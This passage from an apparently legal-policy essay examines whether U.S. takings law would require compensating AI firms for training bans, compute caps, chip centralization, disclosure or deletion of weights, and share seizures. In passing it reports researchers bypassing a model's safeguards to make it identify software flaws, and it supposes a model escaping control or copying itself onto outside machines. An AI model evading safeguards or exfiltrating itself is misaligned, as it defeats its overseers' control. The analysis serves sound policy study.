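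A regulation usually has to cause an enormous loss in value to count as a taking. In 1993 the Supreme Court cited earlier cases in which owners had lost about 75 percent, and in one instance more than 90 percent, of their property's value without a taking. The size of the loss also depends on what judges count as the property. Pennsylvania required coal companies to leave some coal in the ground so that buildings above would not sink, and the companies argued that the state had taken all of that coal. In a 1987 decision the Court instead compared the 27 million tons they had to leave with the 1.46 billion tons in their mines, a loss of less than 2 percent.

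### Bans that end

In the early 1980s, a regional agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. About 400 people who had bought lots there argued that they had lost all use of their land during that time, as Lucas had. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected the comparison by six votes to three. Justice Stevens wrote that a temporary ban does not make land worthless, because the land recovers its value when the ban ends. He said courts should use the *Penn Central* factors instead, and added that moratoria of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

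Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented. He thought the owners had in fact been unable to build for almost six years, and that for them this was no different from the government leasing their land for six years.

Stevens's reasoning fits land much better than chips. The trial judge had found that people in the area typically held a lot for 25 years before building, so a 32-month ban took up about a tenth of that time. If a chip is useful for five years, the same ban would take up more than half of its life, and the chip would not recover its value afterward. A court could still consider this loss under the first *Penn Central* factor. But an AI firm has a better argument than the lot owners did that a long enough pause amounts to a permanent loss.

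### Steel, gold and eagle feathers

Three older cases concern people who lost business because of a government order, and all of them lost in the Supreme Court.

In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate at less than the market price. During the First World War the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for 1918, so the company lost the benefit of its contract. The Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, since "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things".

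The gold mines in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) are closer to a halted AI lab. In October 1942 the government ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping the miners would move to copper mining. The order lasted almost 33 months. The Court found no taking, because officials had never occupied the mines or used their equipment, and because war demands many uncompensated sacrifices. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that closing a profitable mine had the same practical effect as seizing it.

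The Court had reached a different result seven years earlier in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951). To end a strike in 1943, the government took formal possession of coal mines, flew the American flag over them and put up signs calling them United States property. The Court made it pay one company about $2,200 for losses during that period. The gold miners had lost far more, but the government had not taken possession of their mines.

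*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) concerned traders who owned old Native American artifacts decorated with eagle feathers. Federal rules forbade them to sell the artifacts, even if the birds had died before the law protected eagles. The Court found no taking because the traders could still keep the artifacts, give them away or charge people to see them. It called the loss of future profits "a slender reed upon which to rest a takings claim".

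### A 90-day wait before further training

Suppose a law makes a firm wait 90 days after finishing a powerful model before it trains another. This is a stricter version of the wait Amodei has proposed. Nobody enters the data center, and the chips still have value when the wait ends, so the firm would have to rely on *Penn Central* to claim compensation.

If a $10 billion cluster loses value evenly over five years, the economic impact of leaving it idle for 90 days is about $0.49 billion, or 4.9 percent of its price. If the chips instead served customers during that time and earned 70 percent of what training was worth, the loss would be about $0.15 billion, or 1.5 percent of the price.

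Chips lose value fastest when they are new. If the cluster lost 40 percent of its value in its first year, 90 idle days in that year would cost nearly $1 billion, or about a tenth of the purchase price. Courts have allowed losses of three-quarters of a property's value.

Repeated waits would cost more. A firm that finished a powerful model every six months would spend half its time waiting, and if its chips sat idle throughout, it would lose nearly $5 billion over five years. Even that loss might not be enough to establish a taking under *Penn Central*, though the firm's lawyer could cite the Court's skepticism about moratoria lasting more than a year and argue that ten short waits should be treated as one long one.

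The firm would probably care more about falling behind its rivals, but that loss carries little weight in takings law. A lead over competitors is a prospect of future profit, which the Court in *Andrus* considered weak ground for a claim.

### A permanent cap on training size

A government defending a permanent cap, like the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, cannot argue that the property will recover its value. The cap is still unlikely to count as a complete loss, since the chips can do other work. A firm might argue that it owned a separate right to carry out large training runs, and that the cap destroyed all of it. The coal companies made the same argument, as in effect did the feather traders, and both failed. A court would therefore probably compare the lost use with the value of the whole cluster.

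Suppose a firm spent $10 billion on chips and the fast network that links them for training, and under the cap the cluster is worth $6.5 billion for serving customers, a loss of 35 percent. The firm would do better on the second *Penn Central* factor if it had bought the cluster before anyone proposed a cap. A firm that buys chips after the cap has a weaker claim, though the Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that buying property under an existing restriction does not automatically bar a claim. The government could cite *Allied-General*, where the owner of the plutonium plant had invested in a technology it knew to be dangerous.

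If a cluster had no other use, the government could invoke the exception in *Lucas* by arguing that dangerous training was already a nuisance. It would have to persuade a court that existing law already allowed someone to stop the training, given how much harm it threatened, how useful it was and how easily the firm could avoid the harm. A new statute declaring the training dangerous would not be enough. Scalia treated a long history of similar owners doing the same thing as evidence against a nuisance, which favors the labs, since firms have openly trained large models for years. But he also allowed that new knowledge can turn a formerly acceptable use into a nuisance, and a model's recent escape from control would provide such knowledge.

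The third factor gives the firm its best argument, because a cap that affects five companies and protects eight billion people resembles the burden that *Armstrong* said the public should bear. But the firm would probably still lose. Judges tend to be more lenient with rules that prevent serious harm, and *Central Eureka* let the government close entire gold mines without compensation, even though the mines threatened nobody.

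### Chips in monitored sites

MIRI's draft treaty would give each country 120 days to gather its AI chips into facilities open to inspection. According to Scher and colleagues, data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are once they have the necessary security equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move, and their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Owners would keep title to the chips in both cases.

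None of the draft's articles requires a government to pay them. The commentary briefly suggests that the United States could centralize chips by using its power to take private property for public purposes, "so long as it pays appropriate compensation". An appendix adds that governments may buy chips outright, compensate people who bring in their chips voluntarily, subsidize electricity, or buy broken chips at a reduced price so that inspectors can certify their destruction. An earlier version of the draft was published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That version's commentary on chips also leaves large data centers in private hands and does not discuss payment.

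The draft treaty's omission of compensation would not matter much to American owners, because a treaty cannot remove their constitutional right to it. It would matter more in a country whose courts do not enforce such a right, though the draft would not stop that country from compensating owners.

The inspectors raise a harder question, because the draft provides for continuous on-site verification, possibly in person, and the Court found a taking in *Cedar Point* when organizers could visit for three hours a day. The government would rely on the exception for safety inspections. Scher and colleagues cite the two resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant and the rule that slaughterhouses may not operate without an inspector present. Those businesses need official permission to operate, but companies have so far not needed it to fill a warehouse with chips. Congress could introduce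 a license, but *Horne* limits how far that would help. The government had argued in that case that growers accepted the raisin program by choosing to sell raisins, much as pesticide makers accept disclosure rules in return for permission to sell. Roberts answered that raisins are "not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". AI chips would fall somewhere between the two, and a court would probably accept inspections limited to checking for dangerous uses.

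Installing government cameras in data centers might also count as a taking. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a law requiring landlords to let a cable company attach equipment to their roofs was a taking, although the main boxes were smaller than a suitcase. The Court suggested that the case might be different if the landlord had owned the equipment, so the government would be wise to require data centers to buy and install their own cameras. If it installed the cameras itself, it might owe very little, since New York set the usual payment for the cable equipment at $1.

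Owners who have to move their chips would have a better claim. They would lose physical control, which the gold miners kept, but they would still have ownership and most of the use, much more than the raisin growers kept. A court might treat the order as a regulation if owners could choose among private facilities, and as an appropriation if officials took the chips and stored them in a government building, even though the cost to owners could be the same.

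If inspectors could not verify what some chips were doing and made the owner switch them off, the case would look like *Central Eureka*. The draft also allows for devices on the chips that would let the treaty's governing council disable the chips remotely. An owner might compare these devices to the cable boxes, but no court has decided a case like that.

### Seizing or destroying chips

A seizure would give the owner the strongest claim. If officials took over a $10 billion cluster to run the government's own safety research, they would owe its market value under *Horne*, or a market rent if they returned it after a year. The size of the loss relative to the firm's other property would not matter.

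The government would compensate the owner, but a customer could still lose a great deal. Suppose a lab has reserved 20,000 chips from a cloud company at $2 per chip-hour, and the market price has since risen to $3. The contract saves the lab about $175 million a year. If the government seizes the chips, it has to pay the cloud company, but under *Omnia* it has frustrated the lab's contract without taking it, so the lab gets nothing from the government.

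The government has three ways to avoid paying for a seizure. It could invoke an emergency or, in the Federal Circuit, the broader police-power exception. It could also take the chips as a penalty, under a statute requiring firms to forfeit chips used for illegal training. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed the state to confiscate a car that a man had used for sex with a prostitute, without compensating his wife, who owned half of the car and knew nothing about the crime. A cloud company whose customer secretly trained a banned model could therefore lose its machines without compensation, unless Congress protected innocent owners, as it has in most federal forfeitures.

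A government can also outlaw possession. In 2018 the federal government classified bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire much faster, as machine guns, and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, without payment. The Federal Circuit upheld this in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). It reasoned that federal law already banned machineguns and let the agency that issued the rule interpret the ban, so the owners' title had always been subject to the risk that the ban would be read to cover bump stocks. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the agency had misread the law.

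A lab could distinguish its chips from bump stocks fairly easily, because no existing law forbids owning AI chips and nearly all of their uses are harmless. If Congress ordered firms to destroy their chips, the government would have trouble showing that the owners' rights had been limited all along. The government might still argue that it had taken nothing for itself, since the owners would do the destroying. That argument would be very unattractive if the public had ordered the destruction for its own protection, though the bump stock owners had much the same complaint.

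### Nvidia's lost sales to China

Export controls imposed for national security can cost a chip company billions of dollars. Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for Chinese customers, to stay within 2023 U.S. export limits. In April 2025 the government told the company it would need a license to export the chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it could no longer sell and parts it had agreed to buy. It also reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of orders that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

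The government paid the company nothing. In August 2025 it agreed to grant licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue, so any payment would go from the company to the government.

Nvidia's moral complaint is stronger than its legal one. The company had followed the earlier rules closely, and the second *Penn Central* factor should protect that kind of reliance. But officials did not seize the chips, and Nvidia could try to sell them elsewhere. Scalia's remark about movable property also clearly applies, because Nvidia made the chips to sell them. The Federal Circuit had already rejected a similar claim in *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), after the government revoked a company's permits to import semiautomatic rifles. The court held that the right to sell the rifles in the United States came from the permits, not from owning the rifles. A company that needs a license to export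 has no stronger right to a foreign market.

### Suits against local data center bans

Several American cities and counties have temporarily banned new data centers, and in 2026 developers began to sue. These lawsuits are the closest so far to a challenge to compulsory limits on AI infrastructure, but they are land-use disputes over whether a large building that uses a lot of power should go up on a particular site. None of the bans depends on the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe.

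*Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026) reports that a developer in Hill County, Texas, had contracts to buy more than 800 acres when the county adopted a moratorium of up to a year. On May 27 the developer sued for $100 million, arguing that the county had exceeded its powers. Texas counties, unlike cities, generally cannot block development. Eight days later the commissioners voted unanimously to replace the moratorium with a checklist for developers. No court had ruled, so the case is evidence of how a small county will respond to a large claim, but it is not much evidence about the law.

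The developer DC Blox wanted to build a data center next to Nashville's zoo, and sued after the city imposed a moratorium. In October a federal judge dismissed the suit, though the company could file again. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that the judge did so partly because the company had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was claiming. The judge also refused to suspend the moratorium while the case continued. *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied* (Byrom, 2026) reports that the company had 21 days to restate three of its nine claims.

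Nashville's six-month moratorium on data centers expired on December 1, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026). By then the city had new rules for data centers. The Nashville Focal reported on December 4 that a zoning board had found DC Blox had no vested right to build under the old rules, a decision the company can appeal. A lab halfway through a training run would face the same kind of dispute if it claimed a right to finish under the rules in force when it started.

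In July, while approving the moratorium, Nashville's council also advanced a bill from the mayor to acquire the site by eminent domain (Akers, 2026, *Metro Council Approves Data Center Regulations, Moratorium*). If the city took the site, it would have to pay fair market value. The six-month moratorium is much shorter than the one at Lake Tahoe and probably costs the city only its legal fees.

Two cases in Michigan appear to be undecided. The developers of a 100-megawatt project on a former steel site in Gibraltar say the city's one-year moratorium unfairly singles them out. *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium* (Allnutt, 2026) cites a legal expert's view that moratoria usually survive in court and that the suit may be a way to get the city to negotiate. In Wixom, a developer is asking a federal court to strike down what it calls an illegal use of the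 police power.

Most of the developers rely on due process, which protects owners from arbitrary treatment, and equal protection, which forbids treating similar owners differently without a good reason. Others argue that a local government exceeded its powers. The main surveys of the suits, by Law360 and in Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026), do not mention takings claims. This is probably because winning on due process or equal protection may allow a developer to build, whereas a successful takings claim usually brings money and leaves the ban in place. Under *Tahoe-Sierra*, a takings claim over a short pause is also unlikely to succeed.

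An AI firm under a training ban might choose the same strategy. It could resume training if it persuaded a court that the ban was arbitrary, but this would be difficult if the government had good evidence of danger, because courts uphold economic regulation that has any reasonable basis. A takings claim has the advantage that the firm can concede the ban is justified and still ask for compensation.

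Evidence matters more when officials claim emergency powers. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reports a judge's finding that Imperial County, California, had not shown the current and immediate threat to health, safety or welfare that an emergency moratorium requires. A government that stopped AI training under a similar emergency law would have to show that the danger was close, and a forecast that superintelligence might arrive within a few years might not be enough.

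## Takings law applied to models, secrets and company control

An AI firm's models may be worth more than its chips, but takings law treats a model, which is a file of numbers, differently from a machine. If officials seize a chip, the owner no longer has it, whereas a firm whose weights they publish keeps the file but loses most of what made it valuable.

### Why weights depend on secrecy

Most branches of intellectual property law do little to protect model weights. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright requires a human author, whereas a mathematical process produces the weights. A patent must describe a specific invention, and most progress in AI comes from better data, more computation and practical know-how. That leaves trade secret law, which protects information that a firm works to keep secret and that is valuable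 because competitors don't have it.

A patent binds competitors for years even though it is public, but a trade secret loses its legal protection once the public knows it. A law that made a lab publish its weights would therefore destroy the lab's property right in them.

By contrast, a lab banned from releasing a model loses sales but keeps its secret. The secret may even be safer, because competitors can use the answers of a model on sale to train a cheap imitation.

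### Monsanto's pesticide data

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets count as property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency its research data in order to register pesticides. The agency wanted to use the data when it considered competitors' applications, and to disclose some of it. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on when it had submitted the data:

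- Before October 1972, no statute promised secrecy, so Monsanto had no claim.
- From then until September 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company had marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After that, an amended law warned applicants that the agency might use and disclose their data. A company that applied anyway had accepted those terms.

The data could be equally valuable in all three periods. The Court gave the company's reasonable expectations, one of the *Penn Central* factors, enough weight to decide the takings question on that factor alone.

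A government can therefore avoid paying by promising nothing, which seems too easy. The Court answered that Monsanto received permission to sell a pesticide in return for its data. That is a fair exchange for a product dangerous enough to need permission. In *Horne*, Chief Justice Roberts refused to extend this reasoning to raisins, and it does not fit AI labs well as long as they need no license to train or sell a model.

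### Cigarette ingredients in Massachusetts

In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand, which the state could publish to protect public health. A federal appeals court struck the law down in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) because it took trade secrets without compensation. According to Musser, no other court has invalidated a whole statute on that ground.

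The two judges in the majority disagreed about why. Musser reports that one of them treated publication as a total loss, like the beach lots in *Lucas*, because a published secret is no longer a secret. The other thought the total-loss rule applied only to land, but that the law still failed the *Penn Central* test. The cigarette makers won under either approach, but a lab with a weaker case might win under only one. Suppose a disclosure law destroys a lab's $50 million secret, and the lab's other secrets are worth $10 billion. The first judge might find a taking without weighing other factors, if the court treated that secret as a separate piece of property. The second would consider the law's purpose, the lab's expectations and the size of the loss, which might be measured as about half of 1 percent of the value of all the lab's secrets.

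### xAI and California's training data law

The first important AI takings case concerns information about training data. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. They must describe its sources and approximate size, and state whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law covers models released since January 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

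Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI argued that a model is only as good as its data, so developers spend heavily to find sources that competitors have missed. It said the law would give those competitors "a roadmap" while doing little for consumers. xAI called the law both a regulatory taking and a *per se* taking, which courts recognize without weighing the *Penn Central* factors. It also claimed that the law compelled speech and was too vague.

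The boldest claim was that of a *per se* taking. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no one who has won on that theory over a trade secret, though it persuaded one judge, but not a majority, in *Philip Morris*. Hattingh also notes that the traditional analysis fits awkwardly, because a disclosure law extinguishes a secret instead of handing it to the government. That shouldn't count for much, since an owner whose secret is gone has lost as much as one whose secret the government kept for itself.

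Hattingh's stronger objection is that the summary might not reveal any secret. A company with a clever method for filtering data can say that it filters its data without explaining how. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that if the attorney general accepts these as sufficient, xAI will have to explain why a similar summary would harm it but not its rivals.

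It helps xAI's claim that the law covers models released before it existed. California can argue that companies accept disclosure as a condition of doing business there, but xAI cannot undo an earlier release. Hattingh replies that nobody had a settled expectation of secrecy about training data in such a new industry, where regulation was always likely. The same reply would weaken almost any AI firm's claim, and it gets stronger with each new proposal to regulate.

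On March 4, 2026, the district court refused to suspend the law. Musser reports that xAI had not shown that the required summaries threatened any trade secret. So the judge did not need to decide whether a more detailed disclosure law would be a taking.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the institute, which defends free speech, filed on July 22 in support of the law, mainly on First Amendment grounds. The parties were still filing written arguments that summer. If the Ninth Circuit also finds that the summaries reveal nothing valuable, the case will say little about weights, which are the secret a lab would least like to publish.

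### Musser's advice to legislators

Musser recommends that laws requiring detailed disclosure include a way for companies to claim compensation. In *Philip Morris*, the court struck down the entire statute because it gave tobacco companies no way to be paid. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* sent disputes about payment to arbitration first, and the Supreme Court accepted this. A similar procedure in an AI law would give a court less reason to strike the law down or to question the arbitrator's figure.

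State legislatures need this advice more than Congress does, because a company can already sue the United States for just compensation. The Supreme Court lifted an order that had blocked the pesticide law for that reason. Following the advice costs little when a disclosure reveals little. If a disclosure would reveal a secret worth $1 billion, the procedure makes the government consider whether publication is worth that much, or whether showing the information to a regulator would be enough.

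Legislators can also reduce the number of claims. Musser suggests that they set numerical performance standards where possible, since a lab can meet a standard without revealing its methods. If companies must submit information to the government, the law should make clear whether officials may publish it. Musser adds that states have traditionally had more freedom to restrict property to protect public health, and thinks this freedom might extend to rules about safety testing at frontier labs. California's SB 53 avoids most of the problem by letting companies redact trade secrets, though the public then learns less.

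### A model barred from release

If a government forbade a lab to release a finished model, the lab could not rely on *Monsanto*, because its secret would be intact. The lab could still use the model in its own research or wait for the ban to end, so the ban would not remove all economic use. The owners of the eagle-feather artifacts in *Andrus* received no compensation for a similar ban on sales.

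A lab's best argument would be that models go out of date much faster than the eagle feathers in Andrus v. Allard. If a model would have earned $300 million a month for ten months before competitors caught up, a five-month sales ban would cost the lab $1.5 billion, half of the model's total earnings. Courts have upheld laws that caused proportionally larger losses. If the rule also barred the lab from using the model internally, the loss might be total, though Justice Scalia's remark in Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council that regulation may leave movable property worthless could defeat the claim.

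### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The US government restricted the use of a finished model in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. According to an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials phoned at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". That afternoon the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

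The government was worried about a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could find the same flaws. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and customers regained access the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result "a fragile truce".

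There is no sign that anyone asked the government for money, and neither of Anthropic's statements mentions compensation. The company promised the government early access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing and research, so any transfer went from the company to the government, as in Nvidia's deal over its China sales.

A takings claim would probably have failed. If Fable 5 had six months as a leading product, a 19-day interruption took up about a tenth of that time, roughly the same fraction as at Lake Tahoe. Anthropic was also still selling its other models. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might deter investors, who had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, but by November the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

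The moral case for compensation is better. Under Nozick's rule for delays, the government would owe Anthropic full compensation if the company's safeguards proved reliable. Government testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong, which favors Anthropic, but the need for a new filter shows the report had found a real gap. At most, the company might claim compensation for the days of delay beyond those it needed to fix the gap.

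Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued over the order. It depended on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The article mentions no request for compensation. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law.

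Legion had good reason to seek cancellation of the controls instead of money, because the government had only frustrated its contract, and under *Omnia* the customer bears that loss. When the government lifted the controls, Legion got most of what it had sued for, but no compensation for the days its developers could not work.

### A model shared with a regulator

A law might require labs to give a regulator a copy of their weights, as MIRI's draft treaty could. The lab could still sell the model, so it would lose little as long as the regulator kept the weights secret. A takings claim would arise if the regulator used the copy in a way that helped competitors.

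Suppose a lab expects to earn $4 billion from a model if it alone has the weights, and $2.5 billion if a rival also has them. A statute promises to keep the weights secret, but a government agency later gives them to the rival for safety research. *Monsanto* supports a claim for the $1.5 billion difference, even if the research is valuable. If the statute had warned labs that this might happen, the outcome would be less certain. Musser reports that some scholars think the lack of a promise defeats any claim, while others think a government may not make a company give up its property in return for a license. The lab's case would be stronger if it received no license or other benefit in return.

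If the agency carelessly let hackers steal the weights, the lab would suffer the same loss, but courts generally treat an official's carelessness as a matter for tort law and not as a taking. A legislature that required labs to deposit their weights could promise in advance to pay for both misuse and leaks.

A lab that voluntarily shares a model, as Anthropic does with government testers before a release, has no takings claim merely because officials have seen the model. It should still get any promise of secrecy in writing.

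### Weights ordered deleted

A lab ordered to delete a model's weights would lose the whole file, and the judge who saw a total loss in *Philip Morris* would presumably see one here. The other judge would apply the *Penn Central* test, which also favors an owner who has lost everything.

The government could argue that it had gained nothing for itself, as it could argue when it made people destroy their bump stocks. It could also argue that the weights were the source of the danger, for example if the model had tried to copy itself onto outside machines. But sealing the weights in a secure facility might remove the danger just as well, and then Field's complaint about the bottles in Kansas would apply.

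The lab's loss depends on what the law still allows it to do. If it could lawfully repeat a $500 million training run, deletion would cost it roughly that sum, plus any losses from the delay. If the law already banned everyone from using the model, the weights might have been nearly worthless before the government ordered their deletion. A government that banned a model's use in March and ordered its deletion in June would argue that the deletion itself cost the lab little. But when courts value condemned land, they normally ignore a fall in price caused by the government's own project. The lab could ask for the same treatment by arguing that the ban and the deletion were parts of one plan.

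### Half the stock of AI companies

A government could try to direct a lab's work by owning part of the company. Harvey (2026), in *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, relays a report that Trump administration officials had discussed taking stakes in AI companies before the dispute over Fable. The Treasury secretary reportedly wanted to put the shares into savings accounts called "Trump Accounts", while the commerce secretary preferred a government investment fund. They had not reached a decision.

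Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take 50 percent of the stock of the major AI companies through what he calls a one-time tax. He argues that the public should share in the wealth and control because the companies built their models from books, journalism, code and other work by millions of people, mostly without permission or payment.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, the law professor Ilya Somin argues that stock is private property, so taking half of a company's stock is a taking, just as taking half of a house would be. Somin thinks calling it a tax changes nothing, because otherwise a government could take over a house and call that a tax payable in land-use rights. At Anthropic's June valuation, half of that company alone would have cost the government more than $480 billion.

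Somin concedes that the line between a tax and a taking can be fuzzy, and economically it is. Investors who gave up half of their stock would be in much the same position as investors whose company paid half of its future profits in a special tax, which Congress could probably impose without compensating anyone. The clearest difference is that stock carries votes. Sanders wants control as well as revenue, so the plan looks more like an expropriation. The Court has been especially firm about requiring compensation when the government takes property itself, as in *Horne*.

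The argument about collective knowledge is that the companies never fully owned what Sanders wants to take. Somin answers that everything from refrigerators to political theory builds on earlier people's knowledge. A defender of Sanders could say that AI differs because companies copied identifiable works directly. But then, as Somin says, the people who wrote or made those works should sue for damages, and giving the stock to the government would not repay them. A safety reason for the plan wouldn't remove the duty to pay either, because preventing a catastrophe would be a public use, and the Takings Clause requires payment for property taken for public use.

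### The two shares that control Anthropic

The government might owe much less if it took only the shares that control a company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives the example of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. The government could take them all for $200 million, or take 51 percent for $102 million and appoint the board. Some technology companies separate voting power from financial ownership, which makes control even cheaper. At Anthropic, a single Class T share, held by a trust, elects a majority of the board, and a single Class F share, held by the founders' company, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on other matters. Neither share has a claim on the company's profits.

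Porcaro suggests that a government could take these two shares and control a company worth more than $1 trillion for far less than that. Control is worth something, so the price would not be zero. But under an old rule of takings law, compensation depends on, in Justice Holmes's words, "what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained". The trust cannot collect dividends on its share, so its financial loss would be small. Its main loss would be the power to hold the company to its purpose, for which money is a poor substitute.

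Ordinary shareholders would have the most to lose, and they would sue. They would keep their shares, but the new controller might run the company badly or for its own purposes. They could compare themselves to the suppliers in *Armstrong* who lost their liens. The government would answer that Anthropic had warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests, so they had bought shares whose value already depended on someone else's decisions. Porcaro adds that a court might be skeptical of such a novel seizure, and that engineers might leave. A president who acted alone would also face the objection that only Congress can authorize the seizure.

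The plan works better for a government that wants to use a lab than for one that wants to stop it. The government would probably owe no compensation under *Penn Central* for banning training. But if it took the controlling shares and then closed the lab, Porcaro notes, the ordinary shareholders' claim would be easier to make than if it kept the business running.

### The Defense Department's designation of Anthropic

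Porcaro imagines the government might act because the company "gets on the government's bad side again". The first conflict was over a military contract. The Defense Department wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

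The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on August 27, ruled that these measures were illegal. The department had first argued that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The department's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press.

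The officials' conduct also counted against them. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. The day after the department completed the designation, a senior official emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair process and exceeded its statutory authority.

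In Thomson's terms, a restriction that lacks a sufficient safety reason violates a right instead of merely infringing it. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), saying of arbitrary government acts that "No amount of compensation can authorize such action". Anthropic denied that the government could act at all, and none of its five claims was for a taking.

A safety reason does not fail in this sense just because it later proves mistaken. Lin looked at the evidence the officials had and at whether they acted as if they believed their stated reason. Lin also did not rule against every step the government took against Anthropic, since the department remained free to buy its AI from someone else.

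The remedy was an order canceling the designation and forbidding the agencies to carry out the ban. Anthropic had estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and Lin agreed that money would be an inadequate remedy. Before she first blocked the measures in March, one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had already switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The ruling does not make the government pay for that loss, and the statute Anthropic used to challenge the agencies does not allow damages. A company that the government wrongs can receive less compensation than one whose property the government rightly takes, which is hard to defend if a violation is worse than a justified infringement.

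The dispute was still unresolved in early September. The department had made a second designation under a different statute, which Anthropic had challenged in the federal appeals court in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in April the judges declined to suspend it, though they thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that after Lin's ruling, the department told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions and that her decision therefore did not help the company there.

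## Who would pay, how much, and what payment would encourage

American law would leave most restricted AI firms without compensation, but a legislature can pay people it has no legal duty to pay. The Danish parliament compensated mink farmers in 2021 without first settling whether it had to. A legislature that wanted to do the same for AI firms would have to decide who should pay and how to measure each firm's loss, and consider how firms would behave once they expected payment.

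### The state, the people it protects, rivals or nobody

The obvious payer is the government that imposes the restriction. Anyone who accepts the compensation thesis will say it should pay, because it infringed the right. The *Armstrong* principle suggests charging the public because the public benefited, which has much the same result when the danger is confined to one country.

Sometimes the people who benefit are a much smaller group than the public. Coleman and Kraus (1986), in *Rethinking the Theory of Legal Rights*, discuss *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb* (1972), in which a developer had built homes near an Arizona cattle feedlot. The court closed the feedlot as a nuisance to residents but made the developer pay to move it or shut it down. That seems fair because the feedlot was there first and the developer chose to build nearby. The public did not choose to be exposed to the danger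 from an AI lab, so it has a stronger claim than the developer had to be protected without paying.

Rival firms might also gain if a government stops one lab and its customers switch to them. Still, a restaurant owes nothing when health inspectors close the one next door, and it would be strange to treat AI firms differently. A rival should pay only if the restriction gives it something specific that belonged to the restricted firm, such as research the firm had to publish.

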